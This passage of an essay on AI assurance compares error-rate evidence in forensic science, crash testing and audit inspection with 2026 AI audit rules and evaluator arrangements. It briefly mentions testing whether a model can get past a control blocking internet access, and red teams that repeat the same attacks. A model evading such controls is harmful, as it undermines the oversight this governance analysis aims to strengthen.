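The 0.1% figure is the share of non-matching pairs that examiners wrongly matched. The National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022) incorrectly explains it as one wrong match for every 1,000 matches that examiners declare. The share of declared matches that are wrong also depends on how many of the pairs really match.

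Suppose examiners compare 100,000 pairs of prints and only 1,000 actually match. At roughly the rates in the 2011 study, they would correctly match about 600 of those 1,000 pairs and wrongly match about 150 of the other 99,000, so one declared match in five would be wrong. The real share would probably be lower, because most non-matching prints are easier to tell apart than those in the study. A declared match is also much more reliable when police already have good reason to suspect the person than when it comes from a blind search.

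Researchers also disagree about how to count inconclusive answers. If these don't count as errors, an examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would never make one. In a study of handwriting examiners, 114 of 3,713 decisions about samples by different writers were false matches, or 3.1%. *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (Kukucka, 2022) points out that the rate rises to 3.6% when inconclusive answers are excluded. The handwriting study also did not count it as an error when an examiner said that two people's samples were "probably" by the same writer.

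Examiners in these studies knew researchers were testing them. Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, note that people may declare fewer matches when they know this, which would make false matches look rarer than they are in real cases. Error rates have also ranged from below 1% in some studies to 18% under harder conditions. There is no standard rule for how similar two prints must be to count as a match, so it is hard to know which rate applies to a particular examiner.

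These are good reasons not to treat 0.1% as the chance of error in a particular trial, but they cast less doubt on fingerprint examiners' skill, since the examiners rarely made false matches even on prints chosen to fool them.

#### What the courts did with the results

Judges used the fingerprint study almost immediately. In a 2011 case about the bombing of a San Diego courthouse, the judge admitted fingerprint evidence, citing the study's six errors in 4,083 comparisons. Judges have also used measured error rates to limit what experts may say. In 2019 a federal judge considered a study suggesting that firearms examiners might wrongly match a bullet or cartridge case to a gun as often as once in 46 examinations. The judge let the examiner in the case say only that the marks were consistent with the defendant's gun.

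Firearms examiners have since done better in a larger FBI test. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) estimated false-positive rates of 0.7% for bullets and 0.9% for cartridge cases, from 8,640 comparisons by 173 volunteer examiners. A few examiners made most of the errors.

Bitemark comparison has a much worse record, but courts still admit it. PCAST found that false-positive rates in the few available studies were typically above 10%, and that examiners could not agree on whether an injury was a human bite. Morgan (2024), in *Once Bitten, Courts Aren't Shy About Using Bitemark Testimony Again and Again*, counts at least 27 wrongful convictions associated with bitemark comparison. As of June 2024, no American court had ruled the method inadmissible. Only Texas courts kept it out, deferring to a state commission's recommendation.

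American courts have admitted bitemark evidence largely because a California court did so in 1975. They have also treated the bitemark examiners' professional board as the relevant scientific authority, even though many of its members do this work. Mary Bush's experiments on cadavers showed that skin distorts bitemarks unpredictably. Morgan reports that bitemark examiners praised her research until defence lawyers began citing it, and that some examiners then attacked her. Because courts kept admitting bitemark evidence, the examiners had little to gain from a rigorous test and a lot to lose.

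Overturning old convictions has been slow. Alabama convicted Charles McCrory of his wife's murder in 1985, partly on bitemark evidence. When the Supreme Court declined to hear his case, Sotomayor (2024) warned in *Charles C. McCrory v. Alabama* that courts' usual tools for testing evidence "may fail" when the conviction is decades old. Segura and Smith (2026) report in *Prosecutors Want to Keep a Man in Prison for His Wife's Murder* that a judge threw out the conviction in 2026, but prosecutors still want to keep him in prison.

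In June 2026 Louisiana's highest court upheld a ruling that cleared Jimmie Duncan, who had been sentenced to death. *Louisiana Supreme Court Frees Death Row Prisoner* (Webster, 2026) reports that Duncan was the tenth prisoner freed after a conviction that relied partly on the same dentist and pathologist.

English courts admit bitemark evidence too. In a recent murder case, only two adults had been with the victim, and a dentist testified that one of them could have left a mark and the other could not. Sharp (2025), in *R v Hedges*, upheld the trial judge's decision to admit this testimony. The dentist had not claimed that the mark could identify one person out of everyone in the world, which was the claim behind many American miscarriages of justice. But ruling someone out also depends on skin recording the teeth accurately, and a draft report by the US standards agency NIST found that this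 had not been shown.

The defence in that case cited a study in which dentists disagreed about whether marks were bites, and some changed their minds when shown the same photographs eight weeks later. Only three of the 23 dentists called themselves very experienced, which is a good reason to test experienced dentists but doesn't show that they would do better.

### Car safety

American insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crashes new cars and publishes ratings. The institute cannot stop anyone from selling a car, and a government agency sets the legal safety standards. Car makers still redesign their cars to do well in its tests, because bad ratings and videos of crushed dummies put off buyers.

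Insurers have a direct reason to fund this work because they pay for much of the damage when cars crash. An insurer that tested cars alone would gain little, because its competitors' customers would benefit from the safer designs too. Insurers share the cost by funding the institute together.

#### How a crash test changes cars

The institute often designs a new test after studying how people die in cars that passed the old ones. In 2009 its researchers Matthew Brumbelow and David Zuby examined serious injuries in cars with good frontal ratings. In about a quarter of the crashes, the impact was near the outer edge of the car's front. The strongest parts of the frame were further in, so the force went around them and pushed the front wheel back towards the driver.

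In 2012 the institute began driving cars at 40 miles per hour into a rigid barrier that struck only the outer quarter of the front. The first 11 models tested were luxury or near-luxury cars that had all done well in the older frontal test, but only three earned either of the top two ratings in the new one. Car makers responded by extending bumpers, strengthening the frame around the driver and enlarging airbags.

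Some manufacturers strengthened only the side that the institute tested. In 2016 it crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings for the driver's side, and only one did well enough to earn a good rating. The institute then started rating the passenger's side as well. A test can therefore produce improvements and still encourage manufacturers to neglect whatever it leaves out, as AI developers might if red teams always tried the same attacks.

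#### Checking the ratings against deaths

A crash-test dummy's injuries are a surrogate for human injuries, so researchers check whether well-rated cars also protect people in real crashes. In 2011 Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared its side-impact ratings with American crash records from 2000 to 2009. They calculated the share of drivers in left-side crashes who died, adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight.

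| Side-impact rating | Driver's risk of death in a left-side crash, compared with a poor-rated car |
|---|---|
| Good | 70% lower |
| Acceptable | 64% lower |
| Marginal | 49% lower |

All the cars in this comparison had side airbags that protected the head and torso, so the ratings reflected more than whether a car had them. Cautious drivers may choose safer cars and have milder crashes, which would exaggerate the benefit. That is less of a concern in side crashes, where severity depends heavily on the other car's speed. For the institute's original frontal test, the corresponding difference between cars rated good and poor was 46%.

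When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began side crash tests in 2003, about one in five cars earned a good rating. By 2020 nearly all new models did, so the rating no longer helped buyers choose between them. In 2021 the institute introduced a heavier, faster barrier that hit with 82% more energy, and only one of the first 20 small SUVs tested earned a good rating.

Insurers can also use claims to identify features that work on the test track but not on the road. Antilock brakes help drivers steer and stop on slippery surfaces, and engineers expected them to prevent many crashes. In 1994 an organisation affiliated with the institute compared claims for the same car models before and after antilock brakes became standard, and found no reduction. In 1997 Charles Farmer and colleagues at the institute found that cars with antilock brakes were more likely to be in crashes that killed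 their own occupants. Researchers never fully explained this excess, which mostly disappeared in later years.

These checks work because crashes are common. The United States has roughly six million police-reported crashes and about 40,000 road deaths a year. Suppose that one in 500 left-side crashes in poor-rated cars kills the driver. Researchers comparing 100,000 of these crashes with 100,000 in good-rated cars would expect about 200 driver deaths in the first group and 60 in the second, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

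### Financial auditing

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding huge debts. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. At the time, audit firms checked one another's work through peer review. Weeks after Enron's collapse, Deloitte published a favourable review of Andersen's quality controls.

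Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in July 2002, soon after an even larger accounting scandal at the telephone company WorldCom. The law banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors instead of the company's managers. It left the auditee-pays model in place, so the company still pays its auditor.

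The law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors, and Brundage and colleagues take it as a model for a future inspector of AI auditors. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 publicly traded clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It can fine firms or bar them from auditing public companies, and it is funded mostly by a compulsory fee on those companies. Auditors therefore cannot refuse an inspection or choose a more lenient inspector.

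#### What the inspectors find

In the 2023 inspections, 46% of the audits examined had serious deficiencies, meaning the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figure fell to 39% in 2024. For the four largest firms, it fell from 26% to 20%.

These deficiency rates measure whether auditors followed the right procedures, and only indirectly whether investors received accurate accounts. A rate of 39% does not mean that 39% of companies published false accounts. If an auditor fails to check whether a client's software records sales correctly, inspectors count a deficiency even if the sales figures are right. Another auditor might carry out every required check and still miss a clever fraud.

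The rates are also a poor guide to the average audit, because inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier ones. Suppose 20% of routine audits and 60% of risky ones are deficient. If inspectors choose equal numbers of each, they will report a rate of 40%. If they choose three risky audits for every routine one, they will report 50%, even though the quality of auditors' work hasn't changed.

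Audit procedure still seems to matter. Daniel Aobdia, an accounting researcher with access to confidential inspection data, reported in 2019 that companies were more likely to have to correct their accounts later if inspectors had found the audit deficient. Most of the other measures of audit quality he tried did not match the inspectors' judgements.

#### Whether inspection improved audits

In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign companies listed on American stock exchanges. Some had auditors who faced inspection and others did not, because some governments, including China's, refused to let the inspectors in. This is a better comparison than one between audits before and after 2002, which would not settle the question because Sarbanes–Oxley changed many other rules too.

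Auditors who faced inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. This is good evidence that the prospect of inspection makes auditors stricter, but weaker evidence that it makes them more accurate, because a nervous auditor might also issue more unnecessary warnings. Countries that admit inspectors may also differ from other countries in ways that explain some of these results.

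In a 2020 study, Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett examined how investors responded to inspections of auditors. Inspections began to affect different companies' audits at different times, which helped separate their effect from that of other reforms. Share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits once a company's auditor had come under inspection, so investors apparently trusted the figures more. Their trust may have been justified, but the study measures how credible the accounts seemed rather than how many frauds the auditors caught.

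Some auditors tried to cheat the inspectors. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from former and current PCAOB employees. They then reviewed some of those audits again and improved the paperwork. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on internal training exams. The episode shows that firms took the inspections seriously and that an inspector has to keep its choice of cases secret.

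The PCAOB's independence is fragile because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, appoints its members and approves its budget. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and transfer its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the proposal. The SEC forced out the board's chair that summer. The board began 2026 with mostly new members and a smaller budget, but it kept its power to inspect.

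### Power, outcomes and time

| | Who could apply pressure | What they counted | How long change took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | Judges, who could exclude or limit testimony | Right and wrong answers on prints of known origin | Seven years from the Madrid mistake to the first large test, after about a century of use |
| Bitemarks | Judges, who rarely used this power | Mostly nothing; small studies found high error rates | Most American courts could still admit them about 50 years after the first major case |
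| Car safety | Insurers, through tests and publicity | Injuries to dummies, checked against deaths and claims | About 17 years for good side-impact ratings to go from one new car in five to nearly all |
| Financial auditing | Congress, through a compulsory inspector | Audits with too little evidence | Eight months from Enron's bankruptcy to the law; serious deficiencies remain common two decades later |

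The legal power to demand good evidence did not guarantee getting it. Judges could have demanded error rates from bitemark examiners at any time, but when a judge admits a bad method, the defendant suffers for the mistake, not the judge. Car insurers had no legal power over manufacturers, but they paid for crashes and could see from their own claims data whether a new design helped.

What each group measured also shaped what experts improved. Car makers strengthened the parts that the institute hit, and KPMG's staff improved the files that inspectors were about to open. The institute could compare its ratings with deaths and change the test when the two diverged. The PCAOB has no comparable count of undetected frauds, so it cannot easily tell whether a lower deficiency rate means better audits or better paperwork.

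AI assurance most resembles fingerprint examination, because in both fields researchers can create test cases with known answers even when real mistakes are rarely discovered. Fingerprint examiners submitted to such a test only after a widely publicised error and years of court challenges. Bitemark examiners, whose evidence judges kept accepting, never had to take such a test.

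## What AI assurers must now prove, and to whom

As of December 2026, none of the main rules and commitments on AI assurance requires an assurer to show how many faults it finds. They mostly cover who may do the work, who pays for it and who sees the results, and few cover all three.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and give oversight to a committee of independent directors.

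Assessing whether controls work is harder than confirming that they exist. Suppose a developer has a control meant to stop a model from reaching the internet during tests. One auditor might read the policy, while another might try to get a model past the control. Either could claim to have met the accord's terms.

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no mechanism for enforcing those terms. The phrase "morally binding" is President Trump's.

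The companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor may therefore sign a contract before the client has written the standard for the audit. Stan points out that the auditors have no binding deadline to finish their work. The companies only "aim" to have board committees review compliance by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

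In November Avani Desai criticised the accord for not defining who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She argues that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, and that a developer might hire the firm that helped design its controls to judge them. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain if the accord required accreditation, but her criticism is still correct. O'Brien and Miller reported a similar gap in 2023, when seven companies made safety pledges to the White House that did not specify who would audit the technology.

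### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic had chosen evaluators before the deadline was set. In September it named the consulting firm Accenture as its first *embedded evaluator*, an outsider who works inside the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay for the evaluations, and Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. In announcing the arrangement, Anthropic said that funding for such evaluations should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither existed yet.

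Accenture has some reason to be strict, because its own staff and clients depend on Anthropic's models. But a harsh report could damage a very large business relationship, and outsiders would struggle to tell which consideration had shaped the report more.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a different arrangement with METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. A METR team now has access similar to an employee's. METR is funded mainly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free computing on AI companies' models.

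For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed information, and whether its findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much of the argument rests on evidence they can't check.

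The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from more than 100 researchers and practitioners, proposed stricter terms on the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal. An evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer, which would seem to rule out Accenture. No payment should depend on the findings, and funding should continue after an unflattering report. Developers could redact findings only for a few stated reasons and within a limited time. Evaluators could also take their concerns directly to the board.

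Several signatories work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, so they would benefit if every developer had to embed evaluators. The conditions would make it easier for an evaluator to report its findings. They include technical expertise and open methods, but none requires an evaluator to measure how much it misses.

### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. The framework must explain how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the reports that accompany new models must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply by disclosing that it hardly used any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026)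 notes that neither law requires an independent audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) reports that advocates had wanted one in both.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The duty to write and follow a safety framework begins on the same day, according to the text the General Assembly passed.

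The law firm DLA Piper (2026) quotes the wording on the audit's scope, which is compliance with the section on frameworks. Suppose a developer's framework promises two red-team exercises before each release. The auditor would check that both took place, but would not have to find out whether either team was any good. A developer that promised five exercises and held four would look worse than a developer that promised one and held it.

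The law calls for an independent audit, but the developer still hires the auditor. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects the developer to keep it for four more years after a mild report but drop it after a harsh one. A harsh report would then cost the auditor $4 million in later fees, even if this year's fee did not depend on the result.

Another law firm, Cooley (2026), suggests that the law may begin a phase of regulation that adds outside verification to disclosure. Accountants have shared standards for verifying records and controls, but AI testers agree little on what counts as enough testing. If most auditors adopt a weak method, it could become normal practice without anyone checking whether it works.

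The Illinois law does open the results to outsiders. The auditor can see unredacted material, and within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Researchers found the flaws in audits under New York's hiring law because that law made employers post them, and they could look for flaws in the Illinois reports the same way.

The penalties under Illinois's law are small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company that needs an audit, $3 million is 0.6% of revenue. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, so a customer who relied on a bad audit cannot sue under this law.

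Two other states have begun to regulate the auditors themselves. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California laws passed in 2026. AB 1405 creates a state register and bars unregistered people and firms from selling AI audits, while SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on audit standards. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing auditors. The coalition, which advised lawmakers in Illinois and California, expects a Virginia bill in early 2027.

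California's register could become the strongest tool in any of these laws, because an assurer that lost its place could not work in the state where several frontier developers have their headquarters. The register's value will depend on its entry requirements. If applicants only have to list their staff's qualifications, buyers will learn little from it about how well an assurer finds faults.

### Europe, Britain and the ISO standard

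The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks. A voluntary code published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply, and most large developers have signed its safety chapter. Under the code, developers should test these models internally and also have independent evaluators test them. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and adequate security.

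Under the code, a developer can skip the outside tests in two cases. The first is when the model is similar to, or safer than, one already assessed as safe. The second is when the developer searches early and finds no qualified evaluator, though it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer might fail to find one because it offered low fees and little access.

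Evaluators' reports go to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. The code comes closer than the American rules to requiring evidence that a method works. It calls for reproducible tests that measure what they are supposed to measure and whose results hold outside the test. Still, an evaluator can follow good scientific practice without knowing what share of faults it catches. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue, a hundred times the Illinois maximum.

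Britain has chosen to build up the assurance industry before requiring anyone to use it. According to wildandempty's *Auditing AI Without Illusions*, the government considers professional credentials for individuals, certification of assurance methods and accreditation of firms in its roadmap. The roadmap includes an £11 million fund for new testing methods, but no requirement to get an audit.

Certifying methods is the most promising of these ideas, provided that the certifier asks for results. A firm might have a documented red-teaming procedure, trained staff and a quality manager, yet find only a quarter of the faults planted to test it. A certifier that checked only the paperwork would approve the procedure, while one that ran the test might not. Britain could spend part of its fund on the test cases.

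ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, already sets requirements for the competence, impartiality and audit time of one kind of certifier. These firms check whether a company manages AI according to another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers matters such as responsibilities, risk assessment and internal review. National accreditation bodies examine the certifiers' records and watch some of their audits.

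The client chooses and pays the certifier, and customers usually see a certificate stating its scope. The certificate covers management, so a company whose chatbot causes many incidents could still hold one because it reviews each incident carefully. An accreditor who watches an audit can spot a lazy auditor more easily than a diligent one who uses a poor method.

### Insurers and the AIUC-1 certificate

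Insurers pay for some of the damage when AI systems fail, so they have a reason to care whether assurance works. So far, many have tried to avoid the risk. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had no current plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

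An insurance exclusion pushes companies to find cover elsewhere, but it does not reward good assurance if it applies equally to tested and untested systems. To reward good assurance, an insurer has to offer cover or a lower price to clients with a good report. The size of the discount would then indicate how much the insurer expects the assurance to reduce claims, because an insurer that gave 20% off for a worthless certificate would lose money.

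The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance with its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. Desai describes the company's joint offering with the American accountants' professional body. It pairs AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination and includes quarterly technical tests of the agents.

Quarterly retesting improves on an annual certificate because developers often update agents. Whether it finds more faults depends on what changes between rounds. Suppose each round catches 40% of an agent's faults. If each round misses faults at random, independently of the other rounds, four rounds will catch about 87% (1 − 0.6⁴). If every round uses the same attacks and misses the same faults, the total stays at 40%.

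The link with SOC 2 brings in accountants who already answer to their profession and undergo peer review. It also ties the certificate to SOC 2 reports, and the allegations against Delve have raised doubts about how reliable those reports are.

A company that both insures AI agents and sets the standard they must meet could behave like the car insurers that paid for crash tests, because weak tests would cost it money in claims. That incentive is weaker if other insurers carry most of the risk, or if the company earns more from certification than it could lose on claims.

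No insurer appears to have published claims data broken down by certification status. Such data would be some of the best evidence on whether certification predicts less harm. Suppose 2% of uncertified agents lead to a claim each year and 1% of certified ones do. An insurer would need about 2,300 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. Insurers could reach that number by pooling their records.

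An insurer that covers only certified agents would have no uncertified group to compare them with. It could still compare agents that barely passed with those that passed easily, or cover some uncertified agents at a higher price. Careful companies may also be more eager to get certified. Fewer claims among certified agents would therefore show that the certificate is useful to an insurer, but not that certification made anyone safer.

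### Proposals and their objections

Assurers themselves complain about the lack of standards. In fathomai's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says clients "can't really tell who's legitimate." Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says she always has to work out with the client what a good result is. That makes sense for an unusual product, such as an assistant for drivers, but it also gives the client a say in how hard the test is.

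#### Choosing and paying the assurer

Under pooled payment, developers would contribute to a common fund that hires assurers, so a developer could no longer threaten to withhold a fee. But if the same few developers controlled the fund, they could together cut off a strict assurer's funding. A fund that paid all assurers the same would also need a way to check the quality of their work.

Random assignment would stop developers from picking a lenient assurer. The Gujarat trial is good evidence for a package of reforms that included random assignment, but nobody knows how well assignment works alone. The main objection is that AI assurers have different expertise. An expert in biological weapons cannot easily replace an expert in deceptive models, and if the assurer changed every year, each new one would have to learn the developer's systems from scratch.

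One compromise is to draw an assurer at random from a list of qualified ones and let developers reject a few for good reasons. This would weaken the protection against lenient assurers. If one of five assurers is lenient, a random draw picks it 20% of the time. If the developer can reject two of the others before the draw, the chance rises to 33%. Developers should therefore have to publish their reasons for each rejection.

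#### Checking the assurers

Brown would start with accreditation, because buyers currently rely on reputation and personal contacts. Accreditation could exclude firms with no relevant experience, but it could also protect established firms from competitors with better methods. Credentials can also be a poor guide to accuracy. Certified fingerprint examiners, for example, were about as accurate as uncertified ones.

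Accreditors could ask for proof of skill as well as credentials. Accredited testing laboratories, such as those that measure lead in drinking water, already have to take proficiency tests or compare their results with other laboratories' where possible. AI assurers could face a similar rule, starting with work that has clear right answers. Such tests are expensive, the faults planted in them may differ from natural ones, and assurers may train for them. These problems limit what a score can show, but buyers who now have no scores would still learn something.

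A public inspector could open assurers' files and repeat some of their tests, much as the American audit regulator inspects financial auditors. It could examine confidential evidence that relying parties cannot see. But it would compete with developers and assurers for a small number of experts, and it might reward assurers for tidy files if it had no better measure of quality. It would also need secure funding, since a government can weaken an inspector by cutting its budget.

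#### Incidents and lawsuits

California requires developers to report serious incidents to the state, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. From 2028, Illinois could match those reports with the results of its audits. This would be cheap and would test whether developers that do well in audits go on to report fewer incidents.

The small number of developers seriously limits researchers' ability to tell whether good audits reduce incidents. Suppose five developers get good audits and average one incident a year each, while five others get poor audits and average two. After one year, researchers would have only about a one-in-five chance of finding a statistically clear difference. After four years, the chance would rise to about two in three, but by then the models and auditors would have changed. Developers that monitor their systems well may also report more incidents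 because they notice more, which would make good audits look useless or even harmful.

Liability for negligent audits would give auditors a financial reason to be careful. The law is unsettled for AI, and fathomai argues that open-ended liability keeps evaluators from entering the field. Courts have worried about the same problem in accounting. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court ruled that a lender could not sue an accounting firm for negligence over accounts the firm had certified for someone else, because such claims could expose accountants to unlimited losses. Many American states still restrict such suits.

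Liability also works poorly when an assurer is small. Suppose an extra week of testing costs $50,000 and cuts the chance of a $100 million accident by 0.1 percentage points. The week would save society $100,000 in expected damages, but an assurer with only $10 million to lose would save itself just $10,000, so it would skip the week. Compulsory insurance would cover more of the damage, but it would encourage better testing only if insurers could tell careful assurers from careless ones. A court deciding whether an assurer had been negligent would face a similar question, and results from planted-fault tests would help it judge what a competent assurer should have found.

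### Forces present and absent

In drug regulation, car safety and the other fields, change came from some mix of power over the product, independence from the seller, public results, tests with known answers, and counts of real harm.

| Rule or scheme | Who can apply pressure | Who chooses and pays the assurer | What outsiders see | Must the assurer show its accuracy? | Can anyone compare audits with harm? |
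|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody with legal power | The developer | No publication duty; reports go to the board | No | No |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | State attorneys general, through fines | No audit required | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | No | Incident reports, but no required audits to match |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | State attorney general, through fines of up to $3 million | The developer | A summary and a redacted report | No | Yes, though there are few developers |
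| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | The state, which can bar unregistered auditors | Depends on standards still to come | A register of auditors | Depends on standards still to come | No |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | The European Commission, through fines under the AI Act | The developer | Sometimes a summary; fuller reports go to the AI Office | Tests must be rigorous, but no hit rate is required | The AI Office could, using incident reports |
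| Britain's roadmap | Nobody yet | The client | No set format | Possibly, if certifiers of methods ask for results | No |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Accreditation bodies, which can withdraw a certifier's accreditation | The client | Usually a certificate and its scope | Accreditors watch audits, without planted faults | No |
| AIUC-1 | Insurers and customers, if they insist on it | Usually the client | A certificate | No published planted-fault results | Insurers could, using claims, but appear to have published nothing |
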